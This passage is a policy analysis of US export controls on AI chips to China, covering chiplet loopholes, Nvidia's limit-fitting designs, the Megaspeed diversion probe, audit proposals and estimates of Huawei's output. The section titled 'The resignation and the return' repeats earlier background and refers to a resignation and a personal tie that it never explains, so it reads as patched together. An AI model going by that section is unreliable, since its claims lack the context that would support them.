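The foundry rule's transistor count partly closes this gap. At the 7-nanometre generation, each of these chiplets counts as 18 billion transistors, so a package with two exceeds the 30 billion limit. But an approved or authorized designer can avoid this count by giving the foundry a datasheet or other statement of performance, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) explains. If the designer sells the chiplet as a standard part, its statement may be true of one die but omit how many dies a customer will join together. Chinese companies can do some advanced packaging themselves, and BIS would probably not see the result until someone bought the chip and opened it.

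Chiplets also make it easier to lower performance density. A 300-square-millimetre die at the 7-nanometre generation with a TPP of 2,310 has a density of 7.7 and needs a licence for China. If the designer added a 430-square-millimetre logic die from the cheaper 16-nanometre generation, the density would fall to about 3.16, just below the lowest limit that applies at this TPP. The package would be as fast as before but would no longer need a licence under the performance thresholds. The extra die would also raise the transistor count from 27 billion to about 40 billion, which would be a problem for a designer who relied on the transistor count but not for an approved or authorized designer.

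BIS could fix the density test by counting only the area of dies that do AI arithmetic. For chiplets sold separately, it could require the designer to state the TPP of the largest package that the die's connections allow. A die with connections on one edge may have room for only one other die, while a die with connections on all four edges can join a much larger grid. The layout file shows these connections, so a design company or foundry could check the stated TPP if its contract allowed it to examine the file.

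### Does open design weaken export controls?

The best evidence that RISC-V weakens controls comes from the CPU market. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful server cores to Alibaba because it did not expect the United States and Britain to approve the export. RISC-V gives Alibaba a way to develop such cores without Arm's permission. 鉅亨網 reports that engineers at one Chinese GPU maker have moved almost all their new designs to RISC-V because they fear losing their Arm licences. CSET adds that ordinary CPUs may one day exceed the performance limits, and that controls on them would then be less effective if China could design its own.

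For AI chips, though, design has not been the main obstacle. Huawei designed the Ascend itself, but needed Sophgo's orders because it could not get TSMC to make the dies. RISC-V would not have solved that problem, and it does not replace the American software used to lay out advanced chips, which the US government briefly stopped companies from selling to China in 2025. Feng quotes Jacob Feldgoise of CSET as saying that RISC-V helps Chinese companies innovate faster but does not give them "a finished product or a finished design".

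RISC-V and UCIe could still make enforcement harder by increasing the number of companies that can design a chip. Foundries would have more unfamiliar customers to check, and each chiplet supplier might know only part of a project. Restricting the standards would do little to help, because the specifications are already public. BIS would do better to focus on the companies that order and package the dies.

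### Security hardware that both sides can inspect

Open designs may be more useful for the control functions inside chips. Petrie and colleagues want rival states to trust a guard processor that sits between an AI chip and the outside world. With a proprietary instruction set, the states might need its owner's permission to publish the processor's full design, an obstacle that RISC-V removes. OpenTitan, a project that Google and the British non-profit lowRISC announced in 2019, has published most of the design of a security chip built around a small RISC-V processor.

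Engineers from both states could read such a design, test it and agree on a final version. They would then have to check that the foundry had built that version, since a single altered circuit could create a backdoor. They could pick finished chips at random, remove the layers one by one and compare photographs with the agreed layout. This is easier with older manufacturing processes, which produce larger features. A simple chip that only signs location reports could be made with an older process, but a guard processor that handles all of an AI chip's data would probably need a faster process that is harder to inspect.

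Publishing a design also does not guarantee that anyone finds its flaws in time. In 2024 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed a fault in XuanTie's C910 and C920 cores that let an ordinary program write anywhere in a computer's memory. Alibaba had published the C910's code three years earlier. The fault was in the circuit, so software could not repair it. The researchers' remedy was to switch off the part of the processor that handles many numbers at once. States that relied on a shared guard processor would need to agree in advance how to replace it if someone found a similar fault.

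## Relying on one dominant seller: Nvidia and the China rules

Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the AI computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, so most controls on AI chips depend on its help. BIS rates a chip by the performance its maker claims. Nvidia chooses which cloud companies and distributors to supply, keeps the sales records that investigators ask for, and runs the software that reports where its chips are. It also loses revenue when it turns a buyer away, so it has a reason to lobby against these controls.

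The size of the temptation depends on the chance of getting caught. If V is the value of a sale, m the seller's profit margin and p the chance of the maximum fine, twice the sale's value, then:

expected gain = m × V − p × 2 × V

The gain is positive whenever p, the chance of a penalty, is less than half the margin, m. At a margin of 70 per cent, roughly what Nvidia has earned before overheads in recent years, a doubtful sale is profitable if the chance of a penalty is below 35 per cent. This calculation overstates the temptation, because executives also fear prison and lost licences, and during a shortage other customers will buy the chips.

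### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored 4,800 or more on the performance measure BIS now calls TPP and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. A month later Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and in March 2023 it did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800. The slower links made the chips less efficient to use together, but each chip kept its full computing power for AI. BIS dropped the link threshold in October 2023, which brought both chips under export controls.

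Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3 per cent below the limit of 2,400. Its memory delivers about 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35, which makes the H20 good at running trained models. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work, she would control it the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, under a new administration.

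| Chip | Offered or proposed | How it differs | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | A100 with slower links | Controlled it in October 2023 |
| H800 | March 2023 | H100 with slower links | Controlled it in October 2023 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | About 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, with faster memory | Required a licence in April 2025, promised licences in July 2025 |
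| B30A | 2025 | About half of a B300 | Refused it in November 2025 |
| H200 | December 2025, for China | Not weakened: an H100 with more and faster memory | Allowed licensed sales, for a 25 per cent payment |

Chipmakers can legally design chips to fall just within a published limit, and any fixed limit gives them a reason to do so. BIS could respond faster if it required chipmakers to notify it before selling a restricted country any chip within, say, 25 per cent of a limit. It would then learn about a chip like the H20 before customers had ordered hundreds of thousands of them.

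### From a ban to a share of the sales

The April 2025 restriction led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. In July, days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump, the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August Trump confirmed a deal under which Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China.

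By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about backdoors, and officials pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

Nvidia also wanted to sell the B30A, a smaller version of the B300. The B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so a chip half its size would have about 27,000, more than eleven times the H20's. In November 2025 the White House told federal agencies that it would not allow the sale, according to press reports. A month later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent. In January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy to reflect this, covering chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's and 6.7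 times the H20's. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government charges the 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

Very few H200 chips reached China. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had licences for small amounts but no revenue from them yet. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in its August filing that the Chinese government had restricted the sales, and that the company has since stopped shipping the H200 to China despite its approvals. The low sales are poor evidence that the American licence conditions work, because Beijing stopped the trade before anyone could test the conditions at scale.

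The payment creates a conflict of interest. On $10 billion of H200 sales, the government would collect $2.5 billion, and the officials who judged whether those sales were safe would work for the administration that wanted the money. A licence fee that covered only the cost of inspections would avoid this.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how much investigators depend on Nvidia's knowledge of its customers. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, and it became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia.

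Megaspeed allegedly sent restricted chips to China or made them available to Chinese companies from abroad. The company denies wrongdoing and says it has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and take an inventory of its GPUs.

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments published a joint statement describing their investigation of Megaspeed, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises. Commerce opened a case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement does not announce charges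 against Megaspeed.

Going by the public dates, Nvidia thus stopped selling only after the government had asked for its records, though its staff may have had doubts earlier. Outsiders could not see that it had stopped. Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) reports that Senator Tom Cotton publicly asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed in October 2025. The department had already been doing so since the year before. In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Asked about this a year later, he said that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia could still have stopped selling as a precaution, but the Bloomberg interview did not reveal that it had already dropped its biggest customer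 in the region.

On 1 December 2026 two House committees questioned Huang under oath. *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, reports that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance. The head of a company this size need not know every order, but Megaspeed's came to billions of dollars. Teter testified the next day, and lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about chip smuggling, but a person familiar with the matter told KIOS that the department does not regard the company as a target.

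At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

### The resignation and the return

Nvidia sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, so US export rules on its products can restrict much of China's supply. In October 2022, the US restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the rules, and the US restricted those chips too in October 2023. Nvidia next developed the less powerful H20 for the Chinese market. In April 2025, the US told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and the company recorded a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory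 and purchase obligations.

The head of the dominant seller had an undisclosed personal tie to a major customer under investigation, which is the important point for export control. There is no public evidence that the tie affected any sale. An outside reviewer would still want to see who approved Megaspeed's orders.

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nvidia's shares rose 31 per cent that day, after losing more than $855 billion in value around the time of the resignation. A government that worries about such losses will find it hard to threaten Nvidia with a serious penalty.

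### What Commerce did with its own warning

The government's record on Megaspeed is also in dispute. BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. In a letter of 15 November, Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated national security warnings. The joint statement credits the investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under its secretary, Howard Lutnick. A criminal investigation can be a reason to wait, since a public listing warns the suspect, but Megaspeed already knew that agents had inspected it.

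Treasury has meanwhile moved into Commerce's territory by writing the November 2026 rule with the National Security Council, which suggests that the White House did not want to leave the rule to Commerce. The New York Times reported allegations that Lutnick had tried to weaken the limits on chip sales to China, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. One planned data centre in Malaysia, which the newspaper expected to serve a Chinese technology company, belongs to a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. No official inquiry has confirmed these press allegations. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December to the Senate Banking Committee, which has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

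Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and BIS left out "Footnote 4", which extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will now refuse Megaspeed's licence applications by default. This reply is convincing for an H200 or a B300, but it does not answer McGuire's point for foreign-made chips below the performance limits, the kind Nvidia has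 repeatedly designed for China.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to build its own chip industry faster. He says that shutting out American suppliers helps Huawei, first in China and then abroad, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He has estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion. He accepts some limits, and told the House committees that there must be "boundaries", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

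The argument for selling H200s to China is a good one, even though Nvidia would profit from the sales. Developers who write for CUDA are slow to leave it, and a Chinese company that can buy H200s has less reason to spend its engineers' time on Huawei's software. Huawei would also lose some of the orders that pay for its next chip. Beijing's refusal to let the H200 in fits this argument, because a government that wanted only compute would have welcomed the chip.

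The same refusal weakens Huang's conclusion. If Beijing blocks imports whenever they threaten its chipmakers, selling cannot create much dependence, because China can import American chips when it needs them and exclude them later. Sales also add compute immediately, while any effect on Huawei takes years. A hundred thousand H200s would give a Chinese developer as much computing power as 670,000 H20s. Sales may not slow Chinese chipmaking at all, because if manufacturing is what holds it back, more customers for Huawei would not fix that.

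Nvidia publicly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and later the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The administration declined to enforce the diffusion rule, and Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of its defence bill for 2026. Nvidia also gave $25 million towards a White House ballroom. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the donation, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). None of this shows that lobbying decided policy. Allied governments also opposed the diffusion rule, and officials linked the H20's return to a deal with China over rare earths. But the officials who write the rules hear far more from Nvidia than from anyone who would be harmed by a bad licence.

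### Safeguards, and how each would fail

Nvidia has begun to strengthen its own checks. It is appointing a chief compliance officer and a head of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export control, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*. The Standard's *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight* points out that both new executives and the chief security officer will report to Huang, which raises concerns about concentrated power. WXXI News adds that the compliance officer will also report to the board.

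An independent audit would be stronger. BIS should choose the auditor and collect the fee from Nvidia, so that the auditor does not depend on Nvidia for its next contract. The auditor would read the files on large customers, including who approved them and any orders Nvidia refused, and then visit data centres without notice to look for particular serial numbers. It would not have to check every chip. If a share d of a customer's servers is missing and the auditor looks for n servers chosen at random from the sales records, then:

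chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The audit has failed if investigators find a chip in China that the auditor had recently recorded as present in Malaysia. A long run of audits that find no missing chips would also be suspicious while outside estimates still put the number of smuggled chips in the hundreds of thousands.

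The monthly reports under the November 2026 rule go only to BIS, but they should go to more than one agency. If Justice and Treasury also received them, and learned of every addition to a seller's "no sell" list within a few days, they would notice if one department failed to act on a warning. State, Defense and Energy already vote with Commerce on additions to the Entity List, but an agency can't propose a case it doesn't know about. Sending the reports to more agencies does increase the risk of leaks, and each agency may assume that another is acting. The change should be judged by the time between the first warning about a customer and a decision to restrict or clear it, which was about two years for Megaspeed. If decisions still take that long after several agencies have the same reports, the problem is the agencies' willingness to act.

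Congress could also review licences before they take effect. The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat advanced chips for China and other adversaries much like arms sales. The administration would notify Congress of a planned licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, and his committee approved it in January 2026. A president can veto such a resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, so the bill would probably block few chips. Its main benefit would be to make officials explain each large sale in writing to people outside the administration, including the other party. The review would fail if large sales took place without it, either because the administration had raised the threshold for a licence or because Nvidia had designed another chip to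 fit just below it.

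## How far China can make its own AI chips

China can turn away Nvidia's H200 without running short of AI chips only if Chinese companies can supply enough instead. Huawei is the largest of these companies, and Cambricon, MetaX, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips. They matter more for export controls than a new American or British designer, whose orders would still go to TSMC. If Huawei used logic dies from the foundry SMIC, memory from CXMT (China's largest memory maker) and Chinese packaging, no company that obeys BIS would handle the chip. The United States and its allies could then affect its production only through the machines in those factories.

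### Estimating output from dies and memory

An AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, so the scarcer of the two limits production:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (usable logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (usable HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Multiplying the result by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, is a good example because China might be able to produce all its parts. According to Epoch AI, it has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres and four stacks of HBM.

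1. Logic dies. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of this size. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and that Ascends would need at most 20,000 of them. ChoZan's *China AI Chips* gives a yield of 20 to 40 per cent, without specifying the die size. At those yields, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 3.4 million to 6.7 million chips a year.
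2. Memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. A full year at that rate would be 360,000 wafers, but CXMT began the year at 5,000 a month, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI calculates that these two delays cut the year's output to a quarter, equivalent to 90,000 wafers, and assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of it. If a wafer holds 450 memory dies and a quarter of them end up in working stacks of eight, Huawei gets about 950,000 stacks, enough for 237,000 chips.
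3. Result. Memory is the limit, so Huawei could make about 237,000 chips before packaging losses. Each has half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's own model gives 240,000 chips, including some that use memory from a smaller Chinese company, XMC. Even with a yield of 5 per cent, SMIC would have enough dies for 840,000 chips, so only a large error in the logic estimate would change the result. The memory estimate is more fragile. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT was preparing limited production of HBM3E, its newest type, with yields of 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix.

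### Why published estimates disagree

Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's total output in 2026 is 1.5 million chips, six times as many as Chinese HBM could support. Most of the others use imported HBM or a slower kind of memory:

| Chip and memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR with slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C with stockpiled Korean HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
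| 950DT with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

A third of the chips would therefore still use imported HBM, and those chips would supply more than 40 per cent of the compute. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The 950PR's memory transfers half as much data per second as the older 910C's, so Huawei sells the chip for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed than generating answers does.

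Sources disagree on whether the 950PR uses HBM. Tom's Hardware says a card built on it has 112 gigabytes of HBM, and Huawei does not name the manufacturer. If all 750,000 chips had that much, they would need 84 million gigabytes, more than three times what Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM makers can supply to Huawei. Epoch AI infers that the chip uses the slower type of memory because its bandwidth is low and because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for ordinary HBM. Epoch AI's reading is more plausible, but a teardown should check it, because if it is wrong, China's HBM industry is far ahead of what outsiders believe.

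Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000. Patel and colleagues rejected this figure and estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI estimated 800,000. Counting only chips that China could make without foreign parts would give a much lower number. By Patel and colleagues' figures, the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained roughly 2 million dies, and TSMC had made 2.9 million dies for Huawei that were ordered through Sophgo. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend shipped in those two years. SMIC also made some dies, so TSMC's actual share is unclear.

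Patel and colleagues also forecast that Huawei would make only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected the imported stock to run out by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei based half of its planned 2026 production on it. Reported shipments for the first half of the year support the higher estimate. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece that gives no source for the figures. Huawei would still have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million.

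Some forecasts of China's AI chip output appear to agree only because they count different things. Huawei plans to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg. That is enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. Other forecasts count wafers when SMIC starts them. J.P. Morgan's analysts allow six months to finish a wafer and two more for packaging, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, so much of what SMIC starts in one year reaches customers in the next. They expected SMIC to make 300,000 to 350,000 large chips for Cambricon in 2026, while Cambricon's own goal was 500,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

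### Huawei's roadmap and its market

Huawei published a chip roadmap in 2025 and has since brought the 960DT forward by nine months. The table uses figures from *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Tom's Hardware).

| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
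| 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| 970 | 2028 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | 3.6 | 38.4 |

Huawei's 960DT would match the speed of Nvidia's H100 more than four years after Nvidia began shipping the H100. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei therefore has to get most of its gains from larger packages with more silicon, and it also connects more chips into one system. It advertises a system of 8,192 chips, but the one it showed in July 2026 had 1,024.

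Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other in its AI chips from 2030, after starting with phone chips, whose smaller dies make this easier. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. About half of two-die stacks would then work at the phone-chip size, but only about 1 per cent at the larger size. Export controls do not cover most of the machines that join the dies.

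Estimates of Huawei's share of the Chinese market are poor. *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) cites a projection by the brokerage Bernstein of about 50 per cent for Huawei and 8 per cent for Nvidia. Jensen Huang puts Nvidia's share at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Yet Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. That is not far below the $3 billion a quarter Huawei expects from AI chips in 2026, although some of Nvidia's sales may not have been AI accelerators. Market shares also leave out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

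Software still holds Huawei back. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascends, which suggests Huawei's chips are catching up faster for running models than for training them.

### Controls on memory and machines

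In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM itself, using this measure:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for export to China if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack carries 819 gigabytes a second on about 120 square millimetres, or 6.8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The limit does not apply to memory already joined to a processor, because BIS controls finished processors separately. Patel and colleagues allege that distributors used this gap to ship HBM to China on processors that did not work, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. Testing a few chips from each shipment would detect this.

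Since October 2022, BIS has restricted exports of chipmaking machines, mainly to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, and ASML has never delivered an EUV scanner to China. SMIC has expanded anyway. When the United States tightens its rules, its allies often follow six months later or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues, which gives Chinese buyers time to stock up. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but bought $7.3 billion worth in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer that year. A company can also buy machines for an older factory and later move them to an advanced one.

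Servicing is another gap in the export controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. Cutting off spare parts and repairs could start to reduce a factory's output within months, while a ban on new scanners takes years to have much effect.

China has no proven replacement for these scanners. SMEE, a Shanghai company, has built an immersion scanner, but nobody has confirmed that a factory uses it in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built an EUV prototype that could produce the required light but had not yet made chips. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese-made advanced scanners will be ready before 2030. Until then,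 SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and limits the company to roughly the 5-nanometre generation.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. As Tom's Hardware described it after an early amendment, the bill would:

1. ban exports of immersion scanners to every factory in China;
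2. presume refusal of licences for machines, parts and servicing for any factory or affiliate of SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and YMTC;
3. give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and then extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies if they had not.

CXMT is probably the most important company on the list, because Huawei needs its HBM and BIS had not put it on the Entity List. The bill would also prevent a president from lifting the controls unilaterally. This would protect them from reversals like those over the H20 and H200, but it would make a mistake harder to correct.

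Lawmakers cleared the MATCH Act for the annual defence bill at the same time as the Chip Security Act. The Senate version allowed up to 90 extra days for negotiations, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If the act became law in late December, the deadline would fall in May 2027, or in August with the extension. Chinese factories could use those months to buy scanners and spare parts, as they bought HBM in December 2024. The United States should ask the allies to freeze deliveries during the negotiations.

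The Dutch government may refuse. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that he was focused on preventing the act from passing. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, the former security official, who calls the act "critical" because China exploits the gaps. Washington can probably force ASML to comply for now, but that would give the company a reason to remove American technology from its machines.

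### The guidance on Ascend chips

BIS has also tried to reduce demand for Chinese chips. On 13 May 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D anywhere in the world could violate US export law. It argued that the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology, so they fell under the foreign direct product rule and needed a licence that Huawei did not have. Another rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item they know was involved in a violation. BIS had first announced that any use of Ascend chips was illegal, then changed this to a warning about risk. China's commerce ministry replied that companies following the guidance might be breaking Chinese law.

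The guidance has little effect on a company in Shenzhen, but it can deter a Malaysian cloud company that also buys from Nvidia, or a bank that lends to one.

### Do the controls delay China or protect its chipmakers?

Critics such as Jensen Huang argue that the controls strengthen the industry they target by sending customers to Huawei. In the Townhall article, a former congressman compares the controls to a 1998 law that restricted satellite exports and led foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, predicts that the MATCH Act would lead China to develop its own machines faster. If these critics are right, Chinese output and market share should rise quickly and Chinese suppliers should replace foreign ones. Supporters of the controls predict that output will stall when the foreign stockpiles run out, and that Chinese chips will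 stay years behind.

The critics have been right about demand since 2022. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by 60 per cent in 2026. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites new products from CXMT, Huawei and MetaX. CXMT earned a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but the profit came from ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage, so it is little evidence about the effects of export controls.

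The evidence on supply suggests that export controls have limited China's chip production. Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 depended on TSMC dies and Korean memory that it obtained both before the controls took effect and through gaps in them. Huawei admits that it cannot meet Chinese demand. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, over three times Epoch AI's estimate of its actual output. This projection gives only a rough idea of how much the memory shortage limits production.

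The two sides are partly arguing about different controls. Refusing to sell finished chips gives Huawei customers, while withholding memory and chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can make for them. A government could relax the first control and keep the second, but that would not necessarily win back the customers, since Beijing also keeps American chips out. China's ambitions also predate the controls, since it set up its national chip investment fund in 2014. The satellite comparison fits ASML better than Huawei, because ASML already has a working product and could try to make it without American parts.

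The memory controls will probably lose force first. Epoch AI breaks down the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

output gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

For 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or about 200. By 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100. The first factor falls because China makes more memory, and the second rises because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Restrictions on scanners and their maintenance will then matter more than restrictions on HBM.

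Comparisons with Nvidia can also hide how much compute China has. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than the main designers sold worldwide in 2025. The controls could still be preserving an American lead at that point, but they would have failed if their aim was to keep China from training very large models on its own chips.

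### Signs that the chokepoint is failing

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | CXMT's HBM3E yield is 20 to 30 per cent | Yields near SK Hynix's 70 per cent, with tens of thousands of wafers a month |
| Origin of parts | The 910C uses Korean memory and often TSMC dies | Teardowns of many 950DTs find only Chinese dies and memory |
| Scanners | Nobody has confirmed a Chinese immersion scanner in production | SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips in volume with Chinese scanners |
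| Prices | Rising | Falling while shipments grow |
| Exports | Huawei cannot meet demand in China | Large sales abroad without shortages at home |
| Training | Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia | Several leading models trained entirely on Ascends |

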